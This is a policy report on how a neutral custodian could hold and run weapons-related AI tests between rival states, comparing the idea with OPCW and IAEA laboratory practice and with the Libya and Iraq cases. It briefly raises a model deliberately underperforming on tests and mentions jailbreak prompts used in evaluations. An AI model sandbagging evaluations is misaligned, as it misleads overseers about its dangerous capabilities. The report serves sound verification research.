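# Neutral custodians for weapons-related AI tests between rival states

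## What would a neutral custodian do, and why might rival states want one?

A weapons-related test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives real help towards building or using a weapon of mass destruction. Companies such as OpenAI and Amazon run these tests on their own large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and some governments now have institutes that run them too. The questions, the models' answers and the marking guides can all be dangerous or secret, which makes it hard for one country to test another's models. A neutral custodian would be a body that holds the questions, and perhaps also writes and runs the tests, for states that do not trust each other.

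As of October 2026, no publicly known body serves as a neutral custodian for weapons-related AI tests between rival states. The closest thing to an international forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members meet to compare tools and methods. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members, which do not include China or Russia (UK AISI, 2026).

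Suppose that State A wants evidence that State B's models do not help people build weapons, because a terrorist group anywhere might use a model made in B. B may be willing to provide this evidence if A does the same. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued that testing each other's models could calm a race between rivals such as the United States and China. Such tests measure what a model can do more directly than a count of the computing power that went into it.

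The simple approaches fail because A will not hand over its test questions and B will not hand over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. B refuses because whoever has the weights can run the model. Even friendly parties are reluctant to share them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights unencrypted just to keep a set of test questions private.

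### What a weapons-related test contains

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main testing methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming (specialists probing the model by hand) and human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A custodian could most easily take charge of automated assessments, because they use a fixed set of questions that can be locked away. LAB-Bench, a general biology set, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions, and the VCT, which virologists wrote to test laboratory know-how, has 322.

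Each item in such a set is one question or task, with its reference answer and marking guide. The full store of items is called the item bank. Writing good items takes expert labour. For one set in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, none of which can be found online. They then put an error into a step, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. If answers are free text, somebody also has to write down what a good answer contains. OpenAI did this with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, then had an earlier model mark the answers and a biosecurity expert check its marks.

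Even harmless test questions can be worth hiding, because if they reach the developer they may end up in training data, and a high score would then show memory rather than skill. Questions written by a state may also contain state secrets, since state-backed evaluators can build their own national security information into a test, which UK AISI counts as an advantage. Even without secrets, the choice of questions hints at which steps A's weapons experts think are hard.

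American law may prevent test items from being shared with a rival state, whatever the risk of sharing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites two American rules as precedents for controls on AI research. Under the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making atomic weapons are secret by default, including data that a private company produces. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, for which the sharer needs a licence. Both rules would seem to apply to test items as well, so a nuclear item written by an American contractor could be legally secret before any official had read it.

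Reference answers and marking guides are more sensitive than the questions because they explain how to do what the questions ask about. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), includes a mock item to show how a developer might publish an example safely. The item omits the pathogen's name from the question and roughly a thousand words of procedure from the answer, leaving little more than an outline of the answer.

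There are also the transcripts, which record what the model wrote. Nobody chose their content in advance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. That risk grows as models become more capable. The transcripts also belong in a sense to both sides, because they contain A's questions and show how much B's model knows and which tricks got past its safeguards.

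Some of this material can be made safe to publish. The release policy for *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how models disclose biomedical information, replaces agents, quantities and procedures with placeholders and makes the scoring scale, analysis code and overall results public. One of the public question sets in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) was filtered in a similar way before its release. But a filtered test measures only a proxy for the dangerous capability. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework to a coding model, keeps a separate private tier for tests that correspond directly to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. Most of a custodian's test items would be of this private kind.

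### Four jobs that need not go together

A custodian might write the test items, hold them, run the test or report the result. Writing the items takes weapons expertise, while holding them takes little more than security and discipline. Whoever runs the test gets close access to the model. Whoever reports the result decides what two suspicious governments get to read, and both governments have to believe the report.

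Most existing proposals give any one body only part of this role. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, could help to develop common tests. That would involve it only in writing the tests. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a plan for the United States alone, would have a national computing facility host the models while a separate standards agency designs the tests. Under STREAM, a developer may leave hazardous details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent party, which adds its own statement vouching for a test it need not have written or run.

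A 2024 trial showed that two parties can run some tests without a custodian. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how UK AISI supplied biology questions and the AI company Anthropic supplied a model. Both were placed in a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps data in memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved. The trial put no real secrets at risk, because the model was the old, public GPT-2 and the questions were also public. A 2026 pilot has since gone further, using a Google model and unpublished questions.

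Anthropic could accept an arrangement in which the British institute supplied both the questions and the code that put them to the model. State B could hardly accept the same arrangement from its rival, State A, because A would choose the questions, judge the answers and announce the verdict, and B would have no way to show that the test was unfair. The two states would therefore have reason to want a neutral body even if the enclave protected their secrets perfectly, since someone would still have to write and mark the test.

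### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the secrecy problem precisely. Let P_M be what a model's owner M knows and wants to keep from an evaluator E, and let R_E be what the evaluator needs to learn from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty). Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator. If these overlap as well, the problem is mutual.

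The paper has companies and auditors in view. With the two states in their places, its lists look like this:

| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Model's owner (State B) | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, sampling procedures, details of safeguards, sometimes the exact version | Assurance that the testers stay within agreed limits and guard what they learn |
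| Evaluator (State A) | Items, test methods, scoring metrics | Certainty about which version is under test, a version without safeguards, output probabilities, and for some tests the model's internals or training data |

A commercial model may refuse a dangerous question that it could have answered, so testing it with its safeguards on reveals little about what a thief or a skilled user could get out of it. B therefore has to expose the version without safeguards, which is the one that looks worst.

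A needs to use the model itself, whereas B doesn't need the items, only assurance that the testers are behaving. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the way to get this assurance may be to watch the testers, which exposes the items. A third party that B trusted could watch instead. This is roughly the "neutral intermediary" they suggest, which would see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it is entitled to know. They note that this requires no new technology, but they expect owners to resist giving up control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased.

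A neutral custodian could run a double-blind evaluation, in which the model's owner does not see the test items and the tester does not see the model's weights. As the tester, the custodian would hold the items and transcripts but never a copy of the model. Full access to both may suit a dispute between a company and its auditor, but between rival states it seems like a mistake, because a body that held one state's test items and the other's model weights would be a more valuable target for spies than either state's own secure storage.

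Secrecy is only one of the conditions Scher and Thiergart set for tests between states. The model under test must also be the right one, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. They observe that today's outside evaluations depend almost entirely on trusting the developer not to cheat.

### One imagined test

In this hypothetical example, A and B have signed an agreement that lets either request a test of the other's models. The steps broadly follow the two-party procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, with a custodian added between the parties. The numbers are invented.

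1. State A asks the custodian to test a closed model that a company in B is about to release. The request names the model, the threat (a small group with undergraduate science and little money, after a known biological agent) and the score that would count as worrying. A, B and the custodian all see the request.

2. The custodian's staff draw 150 items from a bank of 3,000. They leave out everything that B's experts ever contributed, because B's company could have trained on it. Only the staff see the selection. A knows the items it gave to the bank in past years but not whether any of them came up.

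3. B brings the weights to the test site in encrypted form, in the version without safeguards. A and the custodian receive a hash, a short string computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. Neither sees the weights.

4. All three parties inspect the software that will run the test. Each then checks the chip's attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. They see code at this point, and no items or weights. The machine loads nothing until all three approve.

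5. The items enter the enclave and the model answers them. The custodian's testers work on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most that the model can do, for example by rephrasing a question or allowing several attempts. They see items and answers. A and B see neither. The custodian hosts the machine and so can switch it off, which is the only special power that the host has in the design of Trask and colleagues.

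6. The custodian's markers compare the transcripts with the marking guides. Among all the people involved, only the custodian's staff now know both what the item writers consider dangerous and how well B's model handles it.

7. A and B receive the same short report. It gives the number and type of items, the elicitation methods in general terms, the score with its margin of error, a comparison with human experts, and whether the model passed the mark set in step 1. Neither state receives an item or a transcript. The site erases the weights, and the custodian keeps or destroys the transcripts under a rule that both states agreed beforehand.

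Several things could go wrong even if nobody breaks in. The hash in step 3 shows that the file did not change during the test, but confirming that B releases the same model requires comparing that hash with one from the released version, as Scher and Thiergart propose. After step 7, B may believe that the markers made its model look dangerous by marking it too generously, but B cannot contest marks on answers it is not allowed to read.

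A's difficulty, which is subtler, is knowing whether to trust a reassuring result. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a fairly easy multiple-choice test on which a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it has one. If that pattern is general, a low score can give A the reassurance it wants, but only if the model performed as well as it could. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose, and B has good reason to want a low score. A's confidence in a low score therefore depends mostly on how hard and how well the custodian's testers worked in step 5, when A was not present.

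### Why open-weight models are the easier case

The test just described concerns a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through an interface that the developer controls, such as a chat product. This definition comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the London defence institute RUSI. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

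Most of the difficulty goes away with an open-weight model, because A can download the weights and run its secret items on its own machines without telling anyone. Trask and colleagues call this case "trivial", and a US company has already tested Chinese models this way. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company put its biological risk questions to three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, and used jailbreak prompts (wording designed to defeat a model's refusals) where they declined to answer. It needed no permission to do this. The comparison may understate the Chinese models' abilities, because OpenAI did not give them the web browsing that its own models had, or the extra adversarial training that it gave some of its own. OpenAI chose those conditions, and no secrecy rule required them.

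Weights that are already public don't need a custodian, but one might still be useful for the test questions. If a government announces alarming results about a rival's open model but refuses to show the questions, others have reason to doubt them. A neutral custodian holding the same questions could repeat the test and report whether it got the same results.

A could test a closed model by sending its questions through the public interface. The developer would then receive every question in plain text, and A would be testing the model with its safeguards on. Some developers promise not to keep such data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. They cite the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, who tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. If test makers are this careful with reasoning puzzles,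 A is unlikely to send weapons questions to a company under B's jurisdiction. This method also wouldn't work for a model that B's government keeps for its own use, because it has no public interface.

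## How do the OPCW and IAEA laboratory networks earn the trust of rival states?

Governments are unlikely to believe a rival's account of what its AI models can do. In chemical and nuclear matters, however, rival states agreed decades ago to let laboratories analyse evidence about each other's weapons. The OPCW sends chemical samples to national laboratories, many of them military. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only as they have declared, has its own laboratory and passes some of the work to national ones. Both organisations have long had to convince governments to trust measurements that they did not make and that an enemy may have helped to make, as a custodian of AI tests would also have to do.

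### One set of samples, from a Ukrainian dugout to the laboratory

On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at a small drone as it approached their dugout. The drone hit the ground and burned, and the guards who put out the fire saw two grenades with it. Ukraine asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) describes what happened to the evidence. On 1 March, investigators from Ukraine's security service filmed the site and collected seven samples: the two grenades, the remains of the drone, soil and plants from beside the grenades, and soil and plants from about 15 metres away. The last two were controls, to show what the ground was like where no grenade had landed.

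OPCW staff collected none of this themselves. They checked that the Ukrainian seals were intact, put each sample in a second sealed package and shipped everything to the OPCW Laboratory. They also examined the metadata of Ukraine's videos and interviewed six people with only an interpreter present. At the laboratory, staff opened the packages in front of observers from Ukraine's mission to the OPCW, prepared extracts with solvents and made two sets of portions. The OPCW's Director-General chose two designated laboratories (national laboratories that the OPCW has approved to analyse its samples), which worked separately.

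The analyses found the tear gas CS or related chemicals in the grenades and in the soil and plants beside them. They also found a very small amount of CS in the control soil, and the OPCW published that result too.

When the OPCW's own inspectors take a sample, they divide it into eight portions, according to the OPCW's poster *Sampling and Analysis LAB* (about 2014). They give one to the inspected state as a reference, use two for analysis on the spot and keep five in case the sample has to go elsewhere. If it does, at least two independent accredited laboratories must analyse it. The state's portion helps deter anyone from inventing a result, because the state can repeat the analysis.

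According to Atas's conference slides, the OPCW Laboratory also gives each real sample a new code and sends it to the two laboratories with a blank and a control sample. The blank is the same sort of material, such as soil, with nothing added. If a laboratory finds nerve agent in the blank, its equipment is dirty or its chemists are careless. The control sample contains chemicals known to the OPCW, so a laboratory that misses them could also have missed something in the real sample.

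The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* makes the samples that inspectors carry inviolable and exempt from customs duties. It also lets the inspected state examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and refuse anything that does not match the approved description. In the imagined AI test, A and B similarly inspect the software before the machine loads any items or weights.

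Chemical inspectors have faced a version of the mutual privacy problem. Their main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records their masses, and software then looks for matches in reference libraries. Some companies, worried about their trade secrets, insist on a "restricted mode" in which the software cannot use the general libraries. The inspectors can still search for banned chemicals but learn less about everything else in the sample. The OPCW lists this as a limitation of its method because chemists may be unable to fully identify a sample's contents. A custodian's tests would have the same weakness, since restrictions that protect a state's secrets would also limit what the custodian could learn about threats.

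These protections did not satisfy the United States. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it insisted that samples taken on American soil be analyzed there. The country has two designated laboratories, so it can meet both this condition and the two-laboratory rule. But a foreign government that doubts the result must then rely on two laboratories that belong to the inspected state.

### What the reports reveal and what they hide

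An earlier Ukrainian case involved nine samples, and OPCW (2025) again relied on laboratories that had worked separately. A month later, OPCW (2025) corrected a line in the full report. The line listed a breakdown product of CS as one laboratory's finding in a soil sample, but that laboratory had found CS itself, along with compounds related to two explosives. This minor correction shows that the OPCW can publish a single laboratory's findings without naming the laboratory.

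As a general policy, the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories contribute to which job, and every laboratory works under a strict confidentiality agreement, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy makes it harder to put pressure on the chemists, and it prevents a government from dismissing a finding just because the laboratory was American or Chinese. But outsiders can't check whether both laboratories came from the same political camp, so they have to trust the Director-General's choice.

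Russia does not trust the OPCW's Mariivka findings. TASS, the Russian state news agency, stressed that Ukraine alone had collected the samples and that the Director-General had selected the laboratories. It also quoted Russian diplomats who complained that the OPCW's staff ignored what Russia had submitted about Ukrainian violations. Splitting a sample and analysing it twice cannot answer complaints of this kind, because they concern who gathered the evidence and who chose the laboratories. The network makes laboratory results difficult to fake, but it has not made an accused state accept the conclusion, and a custodian should not be expected to do more than that.

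### How a laboratory gets on the list and stays there

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions for designation. A laboratory must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. It must have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse prepared samples whose contents only the organiser knows. Its latest three marks must be three A's, or two A's and a B. It must then normally take a test at least once every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. Laboratories that analyse biomedical samples have a separate programme, which also requires them to prove their competence once a year (OPCW, 2025).

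Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that chemists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California receive six samples and have 15 days to identify any suspected weapons chemicals in them. According to the slides by Atas, there are six because each participant gets two kinds of material, such as soil and an organic liquid, and each kind comes as a sample, a blank and a control. The test has the same make-up as a real job, and it catches laboratories that report chemicals that aren't there as well as those that fail to detect them when they are. The OPCW worries a good deal about false positives because a wrong report of a banned chemical can become an international incident.

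On 23 March 2026, the OPCW's list of laboratories had 29 laboratories in 24 states, four of them temporarily suspended. In August 2021, it had 24 in 21 states, three of them suspended (OPCW, 2021). The current list includes a US Army laboratory and Livermore, which also designs nuclear weapons. Russia has two laboratories on the list, one of them at a military research centre. China has two, at the Research Institute of Chemical Defence and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and Iran has its Defense Chemical Research Laboratory.

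The marks do not follow alliances, which makes it hard to dismiss the system as biased toward the West. Both Russian laboratories had straight A's in their latest three tests, and the Chinese and Iranian laboratories had nothing below an A. Livermore and Britain's laboratory at Porton Down each had a B. Four laboratories, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had at least one C or D among their latest three marks, and the same number were under suspension.

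Rivals also help to run the tests. In its schedule for 2026 and 2027, OPCW (2025) assigned a Belgian defence laboratory to prepare the samples for the 59th test and China's Research Institute of Chemical Defence to evaluate the results. Norwegian defence scientists are to prepare the samples for the 60th test, due to go out on 16 October 2026, and Livermore is to evaluate the results. OPCW (2025) also paired Porton Down's parent organisation with a Chinese military medical laboratory for a biomedical test planned for February 2026. Every round includes a meeting on the preliminary evaluation, roughly three to five months after the samples go out, where participants can object before their marks are final. A laboratory that judged a rival unfairly would have to defend its reasoning at that meeting, and the rival might be evaluating its work a year later.

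The Dutch accreditation council also checks the organiser of these tests, the OPCW Laboratory, and has accredited it to run them under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for bodies that test other laboratories (OPCW, 2026).

Part of the reason a defence ministry puts its chemists through this every year seems to be that it wants the skill for itself. In *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), which celebrates its 25 years on the list, the British defence laboratory Dstl calls its status "a critical UK sovereign capability". The OPCW helps states that lack the skill by pairing newcomers with experienced laboratories and exchanging staff between them. The network is cheap for the OPCW partly because its members would want good laboratories anyway.

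### The IAEA's own laboratory and its helpers

The IAEA uses two kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples show whether a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium are right. Environmental samples, which are wipes from floors, walls and machines, can reveal activity that the state never declared. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* traces this method to a bombed Iraqi facility in the 1990s, where normal sampling was impossible, so inspectors wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. The towels held uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The instruments can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

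With traces that small, the first danger is contamination from elsewhere. IAEA staff assemble the sampling kits in a clean room at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and inspectors open the sealed packs only where they take the sample. According to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*, inspectors then bag each cloth separately, and the IAEA carries the bags by hand or ships them by a secure route. Its laboratories check the cloths for radioactivity, replace their identifying information with a code and divide them between Seibersdorf and qualified laboratories around the world.

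A code replaces the country and site on each sample, so a chemist in Brazil or Japan measures the uranium on a cloth without being told whose it is. The IAEA also mixes in quality-control samples that the laboratories cannot tell from real ones, and checks the laboratories' results against its own standards. The results go into a secure database. IAEA analysts compare them with what the state declared, and a separate group weighs that comparison against all the other information the agency has. The national laboratories that supply the measurements have no say in the conclusion.

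The network has grown since *Swipe Check* was published in 2017. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports 26 qualified laboratories in 13 states and the European Commission. The states include the United States, Russia and China, but not Iran. The Seibersdorf site has one laboratory for nuclear material and another for environmental samples, and the agency helps run a third at Rokkasho, Japan. The agency regularly sends the same kind of material to many laboratories and compares their results.

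National laboratories analyse most of the IAEA's environmental samples, which can expose a secret nuclear programme. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, written when the network had 25 members, reports that the IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples but has capacity for at most 20% of the environmental ones. The number of environmental samples had risen in a decade from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network had hardly grown.

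Some states also supply much more of the network than others. Seven members are American, six under the Energy Department and one military, according to the Savannah River National Laboratory's page *Network of Analytical Laboratories*. Britain analyses samples at two laboratories as part of its national contribution to the IAEA. The UK Support Programme puts that contribution at over £5 million for the three years to March 2024, covering more than 35 tasks, including the sample analysis. An international laboratory that relies on such help is only partly independent, although the coding limits what a contributing state could do with its position.

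### Partisan laboratories or international staff

| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who analyses samples | At least two national laboratories for each sample sent off-site | Its own laboratory at Seibersdorf and a national network |
| Size of the network | 29 laboratories in 24 states (March 2026) | 26 laboratories in 13 states and the European Commission (2025) |
| Main defence against a biased laboratory | A second laboratory with its own portion | Coded samples and international staff |
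| How laboratories prove their skill | Graded tests, with marks sent to all member states | Comparison exercises and blind control samples |
| Who draws the conclusion | OPCW staff, from the laboratories' results | IAEA staff, from the results and the state's declaration |

The OPCW assumes that its laboratories have loyalties and makes it hard for them to act on them. If a laboratory lied about a sample, another laboratory that it could not identify might contradict it, and it could then lose its place on the OPCW's list of designated laboratories. The IAEA's own staff do much of its analysis, and the outside analysts who do the rest don't know which state's samples they are testing.

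Both networks still depend on a trusted centre. In each organisation, permanent staff receive the sample, open it, divide it, code it and decide where it goes. A dishonest official at that stage could do more damage than any single laboratory. The Mariivka team guarded against this by inviting Ukrainian observers to watch the unpacking, though no Russian representative was present.

### What changes when the sample is a model

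A typical soil sample weighs 250 grams. It reveals a little about the place it came from, and its owner can do without it. Model weights have no equivalent harmless portion, because a tenth of the file would not work as a model and the whole file is what B wants to protect. Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, but if a custodian made eight copies of the weights, thieves could get the whole model by stealing any one of them.

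Two teams could instead take turns testing one encrypted copy on one guarded machine, which would keep part of the benefit of splitting a sample between laboratories. But chemical laboratories have separate buildings, instruments and staff, so contamination in one doesn't affect the other's result. A flaw in the shared machine would distort both teams' results in the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the results were correct.

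Hiding a model's origin is also harder. Its style, its mistakes, or the languages it handles best may reveal where it came from, or it may simply state its name. Coded nuclear samples have a similar weakness because the dust itself carries information. Iraqi towels could reveal the history of a factory, so an expert might sometimes guess where a coded swipe came from. A model's origin would usually be easy to guess, since few states can build the most capable models. When A has requested a test of a model from B, the origin is already known.

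The most important difference from a weapons-related AI test is that every designated laboratory works with the same reference data, the OPCW's library of more than 5,000 compounds. The OPCW's laboratory and the designated ones produce the data, outside experts validate it, and the states on the Executive Council approve each addition. Russia, Iran and the United States thus agree on which instrument readings identify a nerve agent, and only the content of a particular sample is secret. In an AI test of this kind, A keeps the reference material itself secret.

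A chemist can also make fresh test samples from a known substance as often as necessary, and it does no harm if participants remember what was in last year's samples. AI test items are harder to reuse. Once a national laboratory has handled an item, A has to assume that the laboratory's government knows it and that the government's AI companies may train on it. If each item were used only once, the imagined bank of 3,000 items would last for 20 tests of 150 items each. If two laboratories each received a different 150 items per test, it would last for ten tests. If both received the same 150, it would still last for 20, but two governments would then know each item.

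AI test results are also less clear-cut than chemical analyses. The OPCW tests whether a particular chemical is present, and two competent laboratories should give the same answer. A model's score is a matter of degree. With 150 items and a score near 50%, the margin of error from chance alone is about eight percentage points either way. Two teams that drew separate sets of items from the same bank could get scores 11 points apart without either doing anything wrong, and suspicious governments could read a lot into that gap.

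Finally, soil doesn't behave differently because it is in a laboratory, so Scher and Thiergart's warning about deliberate underperformance doesn't apply to chemistry. An honest chemist with a good instrument can state the smallest amount the method would have found. The laboratories in the Mariivka case had instructions to report relevant chemicals even below one part per million if they could identify them confidently. AI testers who find nothing can't yet say with similar confidence how large a capability they could have missed.

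Collecting the sample raises the same problem in both fields. TASS's point was that the OPCW analysed samples that Ukraine had handed over. In an AI test, B's engineers hand over the file, and better laboratories would not help if it were the wrong one.

### What a custodian could still borrow

The transcript is the closest equivalent of a soil sample. A custodian can copy transcripts, remove the model's name and give the copies to two teams of markers who don't consult each other. It can also mix in control transcripts that experts wrote to be right, wrong or half right, so that it already knows the correct marks. This would help with B's complaint about over-generous marking.

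Suppose one team inflates one mark in five. If ten of its transcripts are controls that it cannot recognise, the chance that it inflates at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With five controls, the chance is 67%. If the team can recognise the controls, it will mark them honestly and the chance falls to zero. The control answers must therefore read as though a model wrote them, preferably B's model. Controls can also cause disputes, as one sent to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez did in 2018, so the custodian should record in advance what each contains.

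Parallel testing can also be used for AI models, but the results should be read differently. When two chemical laboratories disagree, one has probably made an error, whereas when two AI teams get different scores from the same model, the higher-scoring team may have been better at eliciting what the model knows. If the marking is sound, a model can more easily fail to show knowledge it has than show knowledge it lacks, so a custodian should usually give more weight to the higher score. This biases the result slightly upward (by about two points in the example with 150 items), because the higher of two uncertain scores tends to be an overestimate. Governments worried about weapons could accept that bias, provided the rule was fixed before the test.

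Blind controls for the testers are more difficult. A chemist can make a control sample from clean soil without the inspected state's help. A control for B's model would have to resemble that model closely, which in practice means retraining B's weights. The custodian might use approved software inside the enclave to teach a copy of the model a harmless, invented laboratory procedure. The testers would then examine several versions without knowing which contained the procedure. If they missed it, their failure to find real weapons knowledge would count for less. The custodian could also vary how deeply the procedure was hidden to estimate something like a detection limit. This approach is inferred from chemical practice. It requires B to allow changes to a copy of its model, and a planted procedure may be easier to find than knowledge that B has tried to hide.

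Regular requalification is the easiest feature to transfer to AI testing. The custodian could send testing teams open-weight models with planted abilities, grade what they find, and publish the marks as the OPCW does. Teams from rival states could take turns preparing and evaluating the tests, much as Belgian, Chinese, Norwegian and American laboratories do for the OPCW. None of this would need a closed model or a secret item, so states could try it before agreeing on anything more ambitious. One test a year is probably too few, since elicitation methods change much faster than methods for detecting nerve agent in soil, so a custodian might prefer to test a team shortly before each real job.

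For the real tests, a central laboratory like the IAEA's at Seibersdorf is a better model than the OPCW's network, because fewer governments would see the test items. The OPCW can involve 24 states because no laboratory learns anything very damaging from a sample. With weapons items, each additional national laboratory would let another government learn part of the item bank. A custodian would do better to have its own staff hold the live items, run the elicitation and do most of the marking. It could use national laboratories for training rounds, control transcripts and the occasional second opinion on a disputed mark. It would then need enough capacity to run the real tests without relying on them, which the IAEA's laboratory has not had for environmental samples.

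## Has an international body ever kept weapons secrets or dangerous material for rival states?

The chemical and nuclear laboratories handle only small samples, whereas a custodian of AI tests would hold the dangerous material itself, perhaps for decades. The United Nations does something similar with the files of its former weapons inspectors in Iraq, which include information governments supplied in confidence. The other precedents are weaker. The IAEA put Libya's nuclear weapon drawings under seal, but they went to Washington. The only two authorised stores of smallpox virus are in the United States and Russia. A Swiss foundation guards a list of dangerous DNA sequences, but it serves companies that make DNA, not rival states.

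| Case | What was secret or dangerous | Who held it | Who could open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2003–04 | Drawings of a nuclear weapon | The United States, at first under IAEA seal | American experts, with UN officials present |
| Iraq's declaration, 2002 | About 12,000 pages on weapons programmes | UN inspectors, the IAEA and the Security Council | Five states in full, ten in an edited version |
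| Iraq inspectors' archive, since 2007 | Weapons files and confidential information from governments | The United Nations | Applicants whom the Security Council does not block, for 30 or 60 years |
| Smallpox | Live virus | One American and one Russian laboratory | Each laboratory's own staff, with international inspections |
| SecureDNA, since 2022 | A list of dangerous DNA sequences | A Swiss foundation | A curator, or by design nobody (accounts differ) |

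### Libya's weapon drawings

In December 2003, Libya said it would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Libya's papers included drawings of a nuclear weapon. A month later, the IAEA's chief spokesman said the agency had put the drawings "under our seal", according to CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix*.

By 24 January 2004 the drawings were in Washington, where American experts were to open them in front of UN officials and judge how advanced Libya's plans had been, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004). Three days later the White House announced that about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of Libyan documents and equipment had reached a secure American site, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *US takes Libyan N-papers* (2004). The IAEA therefore acted more as a witness than as a custodian. The seal let it assure other governments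 that nobody had read the drawings on the way, but the United States then held them.

Having American officials remove Libya's warhead documents did little to spread nuclear weapons, because the United States already had them, whereas many IAEA staff come from countries that have none. But it may have given one rival information about another. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the documents were in Chinese. If the design came from China, American experts could study a rival's work while an international body observed. State A's test items could similarly reach State B if the custodian had to borrow B's experts or secure buildings.

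The seal also came late. Libya had already given Britain and the United States copies of its weapon documents before the IAEA's visit in December 2003, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Libya told them that no other such documents existed in the country, but its foreign suppliers might have had copies. IAEA (2008) describes years of further work, including discussions with people in the smuggling network that had supplied Libya. According to a summary of that report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, including some on weapon design. Sealing one set of drawings could not account for other copies. An item bank would consist of computer files from the start, so even a custodian that could prove nobody had opened its own copy might be unable to show that no other copy existed.

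The IAEA created no weapons knowledge in this case, but the American experts probably did, because a judgement on whether a design would work can help a bomb-maker as much as the drawings do.

### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes on 7 December 2002, because the UN Security Council had demanded a full account. The Council has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten elected ones. The day before, a Friday, all 15 had agreed to wait seven to ten days while UN experts removed anything that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The agreement lasted about two days. Preston (2002) reported in the *New York Times* that Secretary of State Colin Powell and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice decided late that Friday not to wait, and that Washington persuaded the other four permanent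 members to agree.

UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002) reports that the Council's presidency announced the full text would go to members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation". In practice, this meant the five permanent members. The Council had only one copy, and a Russian diplomat told the Associated Press that the Americans had taken it to Washington to make copies for the other four. Russia and China therefore had to rely on copies made by a government they had reason to distrust.

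The Security Council's elected members waited more than a week for an edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration, which RFE/RL (2002) put at 3,000 pages. The UN inspectors edited the chemical and biological part and the IAEA edited the nuclear part, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002). The IAEA told the Council in a covering letter that it had cut parts of the nuclear volumes.

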